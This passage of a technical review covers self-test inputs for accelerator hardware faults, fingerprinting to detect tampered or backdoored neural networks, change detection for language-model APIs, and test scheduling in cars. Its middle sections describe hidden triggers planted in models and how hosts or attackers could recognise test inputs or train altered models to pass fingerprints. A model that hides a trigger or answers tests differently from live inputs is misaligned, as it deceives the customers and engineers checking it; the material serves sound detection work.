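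Peltekis and colleagues simulated an eight-by-eight array of units with the weights of three image networks. Coverage was between 94.1% and 94.3%. It rose as the chip loaded more weights. For the network ResNet-50, it was 88.7% after the first layer and levelled off after the seventh. The tests added 0.5% to 2% to the running time, and the extra circuits took up 3% of the array's area.

Most of the faults the tests missed were inside the multipliers. The tests multiply each weight only by small numbers, but live inputs can be any 16-bit number, and some may use parts of the multiplier that the tests never reach. Peltekis and colleagues argue that the missed faults matter little, because a passed test makes it very likely that the array will compute correctly with the current tile. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it measured which faults change the test results.

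### Tests that bring their own weights

Engineers can detect more faults if they choose the weights as well as the inputs. In *A Structured Method to Generate Self-Test Libraries for Tensor Cores* (2025), Limas Sierra, Guerrero Balaguera and colleagues did this for tensor cores, the parts of a modern GPU that multiply small matrices. The basic unit in a tensor core multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the products to another number. The researchers generated 559 test patterns for such a unit and placed them in matrices. An ordinary GPU program multiplies the matrices and compares the results with stored ones. By shifting the patterns within the matrices, the program can test every unit without information about the chip's internal layout.

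The patterns detected 97.35% of the testable stuck-at faults, again in an open-source substitute for NVIDIA's circuit. A thousand random patterns detected only 80% to 82%, depending on the range of the numbers. Random patterns may still be useful to a company that has no circuit model. The tests took up 420 to 720 kB and needed 21% more instructions than the same multiplications without a check.

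The dissertation *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) uses thousands of tiny neural networks to test NVDLA, an open-source NVIDIA accelerator. These tests cover both the arithmetic circuits and the control circuits that move data. They detect more than 99.9% of stuck-at faults and more than 99% of transition faults, in which a signal changes too slowly.

| Hardware under test | Weights | Stuck-at coverage | Main cost |
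|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers in a 128-core GPU | Deployed | 94.74% | 0.35 ms; 467 kB |
| Sparse systolic array | Deployed | 94.1–94.3% | 0.5–2% more running time; 3% more area |
| Tensor-core arithmetic units | Test's own | 97.35% | 420 kB; 21% more instructions |
| Whole NVDLA accelerator | Test's own | Over 99.9% | 1.3–17 ms; up to about 640 MB |

The researchers used different circuits and fault lists, so small differences in coverage mean little. The method in the last row reaches near-complete coverage, but it requires loading thousands of test networks, which Ruospo and colleagues argue is practical only when the system is starting up or resetting. A car could run such tests before a drive and use an image test library during it.

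### Selected, generated and mutated images

Engineers construct the images in an image test library from scratch. *AI Eye Charts* (Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2024) reviews this approach, called generation, along with selecting existing images and mutating (altering) them.

Selecting existing inputs is the easiest method because it doesn't require a model of the circuit. El-Sayed and colleagues choose images for which the network's two highest class scores are close together, since a small error can change the answer. About 30 such images detected every critical fault in their experiments on spiking networks, which communicate in pulses. Meng, Hosseini and Yang simulate many random memory faults and keep the images whose predicted class changes most often. A test with 20 of these images missed very few faulty networks, even when only 0.01% of the network was faulty.

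Test images can be generated to target faults that ordinary images rarely expose. Turco and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best images so far, to target faults in the less influential bits of the weights. Fifty images detected over 75% of these faults. Chaudhuri and colleagues searched for images that maximize the difference between a fault-free accelerator and faulty ones. Ten or eleven images detected 90% of the faults in the bits that set a number's sign and scale, but only 30% of those in the bits that set its finer digits.

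Mutation alters a real image to make it more sensitive to faults. Li and colleagues used adversarial examples for this because they lie close to a boundary between classes. Their images detected 99% to 100% of the faulty networks in the experiment. Chen and Chakrabarty added a watermark to images and retrained the network so that its answers on these images would change with any small change in the weights. Retraining is a serious drawback in a car because engineers would have to test the altered network again.

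The percentages don't show which approach is best, because many of these experiments put a large number of faults into a network at once. In a test by Kundu and Basu, 30 generated images detected 40% of the faulty networks when 0.025% of the weights were faulty, and all of them when 0.4% were. The comparison by Ruospo and colleagues is more informative about a single stuck wire in one multiplier, and in that comparison constructed images did clearly better than ordinary ones. Selected and mutated images are better suited to faults in the stored weights, including deliberate bit flips.

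### Dependence on the vendor's software

An image test library works as intended only if each value reaches the right core together with the right weight. NVIDIA doesn't publish how its standard neural-network library, cuDNN, divides work among the cores. Ruospo and colleagues therefore switched the network to CUTLASS, an open-source alternative, and modified CUTLASS so that every core would process all the weights.

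A car maker would have to do the same or work out the mapping by observing the software as it runs. An update could change the mapping without changing the network's answers. The images would still match their golden responses on fault-free hardware, but their coverage could fall towards that of random images. The test results would not show this drop, so engineers would need to recalculate the coverage after each update.

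### Faults outside the tested units

The 94.74% figure applies only to multipliers. A GPU also contains adders, registers, memory and schedulers, which assign work to the cores. The images use many of these parts, but nobody has measured how many of their faults the images detect. Condia and colleagues needed special test programs for the schedulers and some registers, because faults in these parts show up only when the number or arrangement of threads changes, and a fixed set of images always runs in the same arrangement. Even their library excluded caches and memory controllers, which the GPU model did not represent accurately.

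### Faults that come and go

A stored test can miss any fault that is absent while the test runs. If a cosmic ray corrupts the result of one multiplication during a live inference, the next test will pass because the multiplier is undamaged. One estimate is that such errors would cause more than 9.5 failures per billion hours in an accelerator with unprotected registers, compared with an automotive limit of 0.2. Running tests more often does little to catch these brief errors.

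Checks on the live calculation can catch these faults. In algorithm-based fault tolerance, the device calculates a checksum for each matrix multiplication and compares it with the result. Peltekis and colleagues note that this finds an error only after the device has done the work, whereas their test finds a permanent fault before the device starts. A vehicle could use both the checksums and the stored test.

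### Errors that disappear before the output

A test that checks only a network's final answer can miss errors in earlier computations. If a faulty multiplication changes a sum from −40 to −12, a ReLU function outputs zero for either value, so the error disappears. Later layers may also shrink an error until it no longer affects the predicted class.

Comparing the first layer's output avoids most of this masking, but the device must give the test access to the network's internal values. This comparison may also raise an alarm for a fault that never changes a final answer. Perlo's evenly balanced image makes errors more visible at the output, but he demonstrated it only on a small network, and an error has many more chances to be masked in a network with a hundred layers.

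### Silent corruption in data centres

Operators of large data centres have published more about real defects than car makers have. Factory tests miss some defective chips, and *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* reports that at least ten times as many of these chips reach data centres as the industry's published targets allow. According to The Cyber Post, the short tests that Meta runs alongside normal work take about a thousandth as long as its longer ones. But they can leave behind settings that slow down the normal work, which is also a risk for a car's computer.

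ByteDance's experience suggests that high coverage in simulation may not carry over to real chips. *SDCs in the Wild* describes 23 defective GPUs from the company's training cluster. The standard practice of running small synthetic test programs missed more than 60% of defective devices. Many faults appeared only as the GPUs aged, and they depended strongly on the data and affected particular units. This dependence on data supports testing with the deployed network's own weights, as image test libraries do, because the hardware will process those weights in use. The findings also suggest that stuck-at faults are too simple a model for some real defects.

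A data centre can take a suspect server out of service, test it for hours and move its work elsewhere. A car can't do this while driving, but it can run longer tests while parked or charging. Those tests might find faults that the six images miss, although a fault that appears only when the chip is hot or under heavy load could still go undetected.

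## Stored test inputs that detect a changed or tampered model

Engineers can also store test inputs that check the model instead of the hardware, to find out whether the model running now is the one they tested.

Somebody may have altered a model's weights, added a hidden trigger or replaced the model with a cheaper one. A hidden trigger is a pattern in the input that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee) gives the example of a face-recognition network that identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as the same person but recognizes everybody else as before. A company that hosts a customer's model might also swap it for a compressed version to save money. Ordinary test images often don't reveal such changes because the altered model still gives the expected answers for them.

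### Sensitive samples

In 2019, He and colleagues introduced sensitive samples, ordinary images altered slightly so that the network's output depends strongly on its weights. The tested model's answers to these images are the reference for checking the deployed model's answers.

To find such images, let $f_i(W,x)$ be the network's output for class $i$, given weights $W$ and image $x$. If somebody changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta w$, the output changes by approximately

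$$f_i(W+\Delta w,x)-f_i(W,x)\approx\frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W}\cdot\Delta w.$$

The owner doesn't know $\Delta w$ in advance but can calculate the other factor, the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The larger the gradient, the more a typical small change in the weights will affect the output. The owner therefore looks for an image that maximizes the sum of the squared gradients over all classes:

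$$S(x)=\sum_i\left\lVert\frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\rVert^2.$$

A program starts with an ordinary photograph and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase $S$. It stops before the picture looks noticeably different, so the host can't easily tell the picture from a customer's image. Each image took about three seconds to generate.

### A model with two weights

A very small model shows why the owner usually needs more than one image. It has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and two neurons with one weight each:

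$$y=\max(0,\,w_1x)+\max(0,\,-w_2x),\qquad w_1=2,\quad w_2=3.$$

The first neuron is on when $x$ is positive, and the second is on when $x$ is negative.

| Input | Output | Squared gradient | Output if $w_1$ becomes 2.1 | Output if $w_2$ becomes 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.1 |

If the model rounds its output to one decimal place, an input of 1 reveals the change in $w_1$, but an input of 0.1 does not. An input of 1 cannot reveal a change in $w_2$ because the second neuron is off, so the owner needs to store both 1 and −1.

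The same thing happens in large networks, where a neuron that is off hides changes in the weights connected to it. He and colleagues therefore generate a pool of several hundred sensitive images, pick the one that activates the most neurons, and then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

### Detection when only the top label is visible

The method was tested in the hardest case, where the host returns only the most likely class. The table shows how often the images failed to detect each change.

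| Change to the network | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger in face recognition | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| "Stop" sign misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| "Stop" sign misread as a 100 km/h limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Network compressed to a quarter of its size | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

Fewer than ten sensitive images detected over 99.95% of the changes. Ordinary photographs can also reveal a changed model, but the owner needs many more of them. To reduce the chance of missing the altered speed-limit network to one in 100 million, the owner would need 309 ordinary photographs or three sensitive images. For the compressed network, the owner would need 502 ordinary photographs or 31 sensitive images. Using fewer images saves money when the host charges for each request.

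The results cover four kinds of change, each tested on one network design. He and colleagues also calculated gradients only for the last layer's weights, reasoning that every known attack had to modify that layer. An attacker can still change the model's answers by altering only earlier layers, but they did not choose these images to expose such a change.

### Exact comparison and false alarms

He and colleagues observed no false positives and describe this as guaranteed. The guarantee requires deterministic inference, in which the same weights and input always produce exactly the same output, so any difference must come from a real change.

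However, computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Suppose the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.50001 and 0.49999. A rounding difference of 0.00003 could reverse their order and change the label, although nobody has touched the model. An image whose label changes easily when the model is tampered with may also change label because of rounding. A car's computer that always runs the same program on the same chip may avoid the problem, but engineers should first check this by running each stored image many times on healthy devices.

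### Images where several classes meet

The top label changes only if the image ends up across a class boundary. A large gradient doesn't guarantee this, because the image may lie far from any boundary. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, therefore place their images on the boundaries, preferably where many classes meet. Perlo used the same idea for hardware faults, with the image for which the model gave all ten digits about the same probability.

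If $K$ classes each have a probability of $1/K$ and all others have a probability of zero, the expected sensitivity of the image is its entropy:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1}{K}=\log K.$$

This is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. The formula assumes that tampering is equally likely to move the boundary in any direction. Real attackers choose their changes for a purpose, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

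Bai and colleagues tested six kinds of change, with ten altered networks for each. Some changes were very small because the attack aimed to change the network's answer for a single image. In a CIFAR-10 network, a fingerprint image on the boundary between two classes detected 35.7% of these targeted changes, and one on the boundary between all ten classes detected 65.2%. With five images on the boundary between enough classes, the method detected every kind of change in every trial. Sensitive samples sometimes missed the subtle changes.

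Sensitive samples did slightly better than two-class boundary images in one case, where a hidden trigger mainly altered the last layer. But they take much longer to generate. For a ResNet-50 network that classifies large photographs, one sensitive sample took 141 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for one boundary image.

### Hashes of the stored weights

A device that can read its own weights doesn't need a test input to find out whether they have changed. It can calculate a hash, a short code derived from the weights, and compare it with the code of the tested model. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use an eight-bit code for each layer they check. The program has a table $T$ that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. It reads the layer's weights $x_1,x_2,\dots$ one byte at a time and updates the code $h$ at each step:

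$$h_i=T[h_{i-1}\oplus x_i].$$

As in TERMon's circuit, $\oplus$ marks the positions where two codes differ. Changing a single byte always changes the final code, because no number appears twice in the table. If several bytes change, there is a 1 in 256 chance (about 0.4%) that a later change cancels the effect of an earlier one. A second code with a different table would reduce this chance to about 1 in 65,000.

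To save time, HASHTAG checks only the layers in which a changed weight would do the most damage. By checking one to five layers, it detected every attack in 50 trials on each of six image networks. It uses 257 bytes per layer, one for the code and 256 for the table. On the Jetson TX2, an embedded computer board, a check took at most 1.8 milliseconds, while a single inference took at least 59. It raised no false alarms, because unchanged weights always give the same code.

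The perfect detection rate was measured against an attack that searches for the most damaging bits and doesn't try to avoid the checked layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker knows which layers are checked, so a more careful attacker could alter the others. Hashing every layer would prevent this but take longer. The device must also keep secret the order in which it reads the weights, or the attacker could work out changes that leave the hash the same.

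### Power measurements on very small devices

A company that buys a licensed model may have no access to its weights, and the seller may refuse to provide sensitive images because they could reveal details of the model. Paul and Zuzak's *Michscan* checks such a model by measuring the device's power use. The method needs a fixed test input, but any input will do, and nobody has to look at the model's answer.

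They tested it on a microcontroller, a very small computer on a single chip. Before deployment, they ran the known good model 500 times on the same input and recorded the power use each time. They filtered out most of the noise, kept one recording as a template and calculated how closely each of the other 499 matched it. To check the device later, they run the same input five more times and use a statistical test to see whether the new recordings match the template less well than the original 499 did.

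With five runs, the method detected all 1,200 altered models, including some with only four changed weights, and raised no false alarms in 400 healthy cases. With three runs, it detected only 9% to 27% of the models with four changed weights and raised false alarms in 26% to 77% of the healthy cases, depending on the network.

Every device needs its own template, and an authorized update makes the old one useless. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that a failing component or a change in the environment can alter power use in the same way as tampering. The method suits a remote sensor that runs one small model better than a car's main computer, where many programs affect the power supply at once.

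| Check | Access it requires | Where it fits best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The stored weights | A device whose software the engineers control | Calculation errors; changes in unchecked layers |
| Sensitive or boundary images | The original model to create them; afterwards only the deployed model's answers | A model on somebody else's computer | Changes that leave these answers the same |
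| Power measurement | The device's power supply; a period with a known good model | A licensed model on a microcontroller | Changes too small to stand out from the noise |

A car maker can read the weights in its own cars, so a hash is the obvious first choice. Stored images are also useful because they test the whole path from input to output. For example, the weights file may have the correct hash while the program is using weights from a different file.

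### Language models behind an API

Customers usually reach large language models through an API, a network interface for programs, so they can't read the model's weights or measure its power use. They also can't expect identical answers to the same input, because a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Even the token probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because the provider processes requests in groups and may use different chips.

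The provider's own tests can miss a serious problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025:

- A routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how the company spread the load then raised this to 16% in the worst hour.
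- A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. The same request could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had tried its changes on small groups of users first. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Symptoms also varied between users, which made the complaints hard to trace to a cause. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

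The second and third bugs were in the software that generates tokens, so a hash of the weights would not have revealed them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported another drop in quality in its coding product. One cause was an added instruction to write less, which, combined with other changes, made the model worse at coding. The company's evaluations again did not reproduce the problem at first.

### Tracking log probabilities

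Customers can run their own checks if they compare many answers statistically. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens). These provide much more information than the chosen token does.

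They collect several replies from each of two periods and average the log probability of each token. The test statistic is the average difference between the two periods:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. If one token's average falls from −0.5 to −0.6 and another's from −1.2 to −1.5, then $S$ is 0.2. To judge whether this is unusual, they mix the replies from both periods and split them at random many times. If random splits rarely produce such a large value, the model has probably changed.

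Log-probability tracking with one request an hour costs about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. In tests of all three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small language models, log-probability tracking had an AUROC of 91.5%, compared with 67.0% and 87.8% for the older methods. It could detect the change from a single step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples), but it was worse at detecting a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

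The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. An endpoint is an address at which a provider offers a particular model.

They also monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. They name four providers that were asked about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so none confirmed a change. The field results therefore show that outputs shifted, but not how many alarms were correct.

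### Prompts with nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the model's answers. It looks for border inputs, prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied, similar to images on the boundary between classes.

The method depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. If token $i$ has a score of $z_i$, the model picks it with probability

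$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that two tokens are tied, and that a small change in the model puts one ahead by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only from 50% to 50.5%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%. If one token was already far ahead, the same change would have no visible effect at the lower temperature, because the model would pick that token every time anyway.

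Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and small variations in the calculation make them common in practice. To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keep the ones that don't get the same answer every time. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs. To check the model later, they collect three new answers to each.

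Using five prompts prevents many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, a healthy model has a one in four chance of giving the same token three times in a row. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is

$$\left(\frac14\right)^5=\frac{1}{1024},$$

or about 0.1%. After a change, most border inputs tend to settle on one token.

The method had an AUROC of 90% on altered versions of nine language models, almost as good as log-probability tracking. The best competing text-only method reached 61% at the same cost. The AUROC was still 87% after a single step of fine-tuning.

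Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. But they counted a change only after the answers had stayed different for at least four days, which would be too slow for an urgent alarm.

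### Fixed prompts and accumulated evidence

Border inputs are specific to a model, so the tester may have to find new ones after each change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use the same set of ordinary prompts for every model. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests to collect one fingerprint of an endpoint. It turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares fingerprints by their energy distance:

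$$2\,\mathbb E|X-Y|-\mathbb E|X-X'|-\mathbb E|Y-Y'|.$$

The first term measures how far the old answers $X$ are from the new answers $Y$, and the other two subtract the normal variation within each group. For example, suppose each answer is either 0 or 1. If both groups are half zeros and half ones, the distance is $2\times0.5-0.5-0.5=0$. If all the old answers are 0 and all the new ones are 1, the distance is 2.

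The monitor compares each new fingerprint with the first one and combines the evidence from all comparisons so far. It reports a change when the total passes a limit. Sequential statistics like this keep false alarms from building up over repeated tests.

In controlled tests, the first fingerprint after each change detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and weights stored with less precision. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 18 hours at one per hour. Leshin and colleagues do not report detection rates over many trials. Most of these researchers work for Project VAIL, which runs the service.

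They also compared providers of the same model, Kimi-K2. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint from DeepInfra indicated a change, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable throughout.

| Method | What the endpoint must return | Requests | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | One an hour; 24 in each period compared | $0.14 a year |
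| Border inputs | Text | 15 per check | $0.52 a year for hourly checks |
| Fixed prompt set | Text | 800 per fingerprint | Not given |

(The two costs use different prices, so they are not directly comparable.)

A fault that affects only some requests is much harder to find. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, 15 independent requests would have had an 11% chance of including at least one sent to a wrong server. A set of 800 would have included about six affected requests, which might still have been indistinguishable from normal variation.

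### Hosts that recognize the test inputs

A dishonest host could recognize the test inputs, answer them with the original model and send everything else to a cheaper one. A one-letter prompt that requests a single token is particularly easy to recognize. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in log-probability tracking, and add that a host could also store the old answers or refuse very short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there, though the change may have been unrelated to monitoring.

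Testers can make their inputs harder to recognize by choosing natural-looking ones and replacing them often. Bai and colleagues simulated an attacker who had obtained 1,000 fingerprint images and trained the altered network to give the expected answers to all of them. Testing with those images then failed to detect the change, but the detection rate with new images fell by only about 10%. In a study by He and colleagues, similar training even made the altered network easier to detect with new sensitive samples. Both results depend on keeping the new inputs secret until the test.

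The same precaution applies to language models. *KBF* (2026) is a method for auditing companies that resell access to models and may profit from substituting a cheaper one. It uses harmless questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, and the tester can keep replacing them. A reseller that has to guess which requests are tests risks answering some tests with the wrong model.

However, no set of questions rules out deception, because the tester sees only the answers that the host chooses to return. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced each answer would be stronger evidence. Chauvin and colleagues note that generating such a proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is too slow for ordinary use.

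### Changes that do no harm

A detected change may be harmless. When Stability Monitor raised an alarm for the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. In another case, Chauvin and colleagues found that the names of the tokens had changed while their probabilities had stayed the same.

Whether this matters depends on what the customer wants to know. Researchers who need to repeat an experiment exactly may care about any change. For a car maker, an unauthorized change to the weights is a fault even if the car still drives well, because the safety tests covered a different model. A company that uses a language model to sort its mail may only want to know whether the answers have got worse. It can use a cheap, sensitive check to decide when to run a more expensive quality test.

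Newer methods are designed to detect a substituted model and ignore legitimate differences. *AgentProv* (2026) asks a model to choose a software tool for a task and compares its choices with those of a trusted copy, since small changes in the wording of a prompt rarely affect these choices. It told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested. *API-TAIL* (2026) sets its alarm limit using many legitimate ways of running the same model. All 26 legitimate endpoints in its tests met the false-alarm criterion, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect a host that used another model for 10% of its answers. By design, such methods may miss a small change in the original model that a border input would reveal.

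## Fitting the checks into limited time, memory and energy

A car's computer has to run these checks on the same hardware that interprets camera images and controls the car. Control tasks have deadlines, because a correct steering command is useless if it arrives after the car has left its lane. Engineers call a deadline hard if a single miss counts as a failure, and soft if the system can tolerate an occasional miss. Every check uses processor time, memory bandwidth and energy that the control tasks may need, so a check with high coverage can still be impractical.

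### Worst-case execution time

To guarantee that a task meets a hard deadline, engineers need to know its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on its hardware. Girbal, Le Rhun and colleagues explain in *Safety & Security Monitoring Convergence at the Dawn of Open Hardware* that engineers usually estimate this time by analysing the program, modelling the hardware and measuring many runs. They then add a safety margin, because the slowest run they measured may not be the slowest possible. For example, if the slowest of a million inferences took 22 milliseconds, they might plan for 25. The margin needs to be large enough to prevent missed deadlines without leaving the processor idle more than necessary.

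Monitors that only observe the system also take time, but the amount varies widely. Girbal and colleagues report that one tool needs less than 190 nanoseconds to read a processor's built-in event counters. Logging an aircraft program's calls to its operating system made the calls 2.7% slower. But checking every jump against a list of permitted jumps increased the running time of programs with many jumps by up to 55%. Iyenghar, Pulvermueller and colleagues (2013) warn in *Time and memory-aware runtime monitoring for executing model-based test cases* that code added for testing can slow an embedded system unpredictably, and they describe both an on-chip monitor and a software one.

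### How often to test

The fault-tolerant time interval $F$ limits how long the whole response to a fault can take. Suppose a device starts a test every $T$ seconds, each test takes $C$ seconds, and the car needs $R$ seconds to reach a safe state after an alarm. In the worst case, a fault begins just after a test has started and already checked the faulty part, so that test passes. The next test starts $T$ seconds later and raises the alarm after another $C$ seconds, and the car is safe $R$ seconds after that. Engineers therefore need

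$$T+C+R<F.$$

The condition covers only faults that the test can detect and that are still present when it runs.

Engineers can split a test that is too long for one gap between control tasks. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Automotive Test Moves In-System*, Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA gives the example of a test split into ten pieces, with one piece running every couple of hundred milliseconds. Each piece then runs once every two seconds, so $T$ is two seconds for any fault that only one piece can detect, even though the device runs a piece five times a second.

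### An example with a camera network

In an invented example, a camera delivers 30 images a second, so a new one arrives every 33.3 milliseconds. The network needs at most 25 milliseconds per image, which leaves at least 8.3 milliseconds free. A stored test takes 0.35 milliseconds and always starts 25 milliseconds after an image arrives. The car needs 50 milliseconds to react to an alarm, and the fault-tolerant time interval is 150 milliseconds.

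| When the test runs | Share of processor time | Worst detection delay | Delay plus reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every image | 1.05% | 33.7 ms | 83.7 ms |
| After every second image | 0.53% | 67.0 ms | 117.0 ms |
| After every third image | 0.35% | 100.35 ms | 150.35 ms |
| Once a second | 0.035% | 1,000.35 ms | 1,050.35 ms |

Testing after every image raises the processor's load from 75% to about 76% and uses 4% of the spare time. Testing once a second takes almost no time, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second could cover 20 metres before the alarm. Testing after every third image exceeds the time limit by 0.35 milliseconds because the test takes time to run.

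Testing after every second image is enough if every test runs on schedule. However, Ted Chua of Cadence points out in the same article that a car should not start a test in the middle of emergency braking. A car that normally tests after every image can skip one test and still meet the limit, but if it normally tests after every second image, skipping one leaves a gap of 133 milliseconds, which is too long.

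### Start-up, shutdown and idle time

Engineers can choose among several times to run a test. The times for start-up and shutdown come from Semiconductor Engineering.

| When | Time available | Suitable tests | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | About 200 ms | Tests that need the whole processor | Cannot find faults that begin during the drive |
| Shutdown | About 10 s | Long tests, such as memory stress tests | Finds faults that began during the drive only after it has ended |
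| Idle slots, including gaps between inferences | Often a few milliseconds | Stored test images; short pieces of longer tests | Can delay control tasks if an estimate is wrong |
| In parallel hardware | Continuous, or one core at a time | Tests of processor circuits | Needs spare cores or a redesigned chip |

A robotaxi may start up only once every ten hours, so start-up and shutdown tests are much less useful for it than for a private car. Tests can't reliably run at red lights either, because nobody knows when the next one will come or how long it will last.

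In *A Decentralized Scheduler for On-line Self-test Routines* (2019), Floridia, Piumatti and colleagues measured start-up tests on a three-core STMicroelectronics automotive chip. Their library of 104 test programs took up 429 kB and detected 84.41% of a core's stuck-at faults. Only 34 of the programs could also run during normal operation. The other 70 could not be interrupted, and they changed settings that other software depends on.

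At the chip's default speed of 16 MHz, one core finished the tests in 29 milliseconds. Testing three cores took 88 milliseconds one after another and 57 milliseconds at the same time. The simultaneous tests were slowed partly because 13 programs needed the same region of memory, which only one core could use at a time. The cores also had to fetch their code from a shared flash memory. Giving each core its own copy of the code would reduce the waiting but use two to three times as much flash.

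The order of the tests also affected how long testing took. In the fastest schedule, the first core to claim the shared region ran all 13 programs before releasing it, while the other cores ran different tests. When the cores released the region between programs, start-up times became unpredictable. In one case, reducing the number of programs that used the region from 19 to 18 made parallel testing slower than testing the cores one by one.

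During operation, tests compete with other work for idle time. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) describes a scheduler that can use spare time for tasks with soft deadlines while protecting tasks with hard deadlines. Running the scheduler more often lets it respond sooner to new tasks but takes more time, so the timing calculation includes an upper limit on this overhead.

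A stored test needs its own hard deadline, even though a single late test does no direct harm. If the test runs only when time is left over, there is no limit on $T$, and engineers can't guarantee the timing condition. A busy junction, for example, could keep the processor occupied and stop the tests just when a fault would be most dangerous.

### Contention between cores

All these calculations assume that engineers know how long a test takes. On a multicore chip, that time depends on what the other cores are doing, because the cores share caches, connections and memory. Girbal and colleagues note that multicore chips improve average performance but make the worst case much worse. A test that takes 0.35 milliseconds on an otherwise idle chip may take longer while other programs are using the memory, and its own memory traffic can slow those programs down.

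Contention can also stop a test from detecting faults. Floridia, Carmona and colleagues studied this on a three-core automotive chip in *Deterministic Cache-based Execution of On-line Self-Test Routines* (2020). During its tests, a core spent 200,679 clock cycles waiting for instructions when it was the only one active, and an average of 1,878,336 cycles, more than nine times as many, when all three were active.

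These delays matter because some circuits are used only when instructions follow each other closely. If an instruction needs the result of the one before it, a direct connection can pass the result on before the processor has stored it. A test of this connection must run the two instructions back to back. If memory traffic delays the second instruction, it reads the stored result instead. The answer is still correct, so the test passes without using the connection.

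Floridia and colleagues simulated the test with different numbers of active cores and different positions of the code in memory. For one core, fault coverage of these connections ranged from 64% to 80%, but the test produced the same result every time, so nobody could have detected the drop in coverage from the results. Other tests, which also checked how long the processor had waited, failed on the healthy chip whenever several cores were active.

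The researchers solved both problems by running each test twice from the core's private cache, a small, fast memory that other cores don't use. The first run loads the code and data into the cache, and only the second run counts. Coverage then stayed at 82% in every configuration. The test has to fit into the cache and run without interruption, so the method is better suited to start-up than to short gaps during a drive.

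An image test library should be less sensitive to delays, because a multiplier receives the same numbers however long they take to arrive. Its running time can still vary, so engineers also need to limit contention. Girbal and colleagues describe MemGuard, which counts the memory accesses of each part of the system and enforces a budget. *Work-in-Progress* (2024) proposes a processor for neural networks in which each core has its own local memory and a central unit controls all transfers. The researchers had built the main hardware components but had not yet evaluated the design.

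### Tests in parallel hardware

A chip can run tests in parallel with the control software to avoid interrupting it. With four cores, for example, engineers can test one core at a time while the other three keep working. *Non-interfering On-line and In-field SoC Testing* (Strauch, 2024) describes a chip on which the tests and the control software share the same circuits.

Normally, a signal has to pass through a whole block of logic in one clock cycle. Strauch adds registers that divide the block into four stages, which allows a faster clock. Four programs can then share the circuit, each with its data in a different stage, and one of them can be a test.

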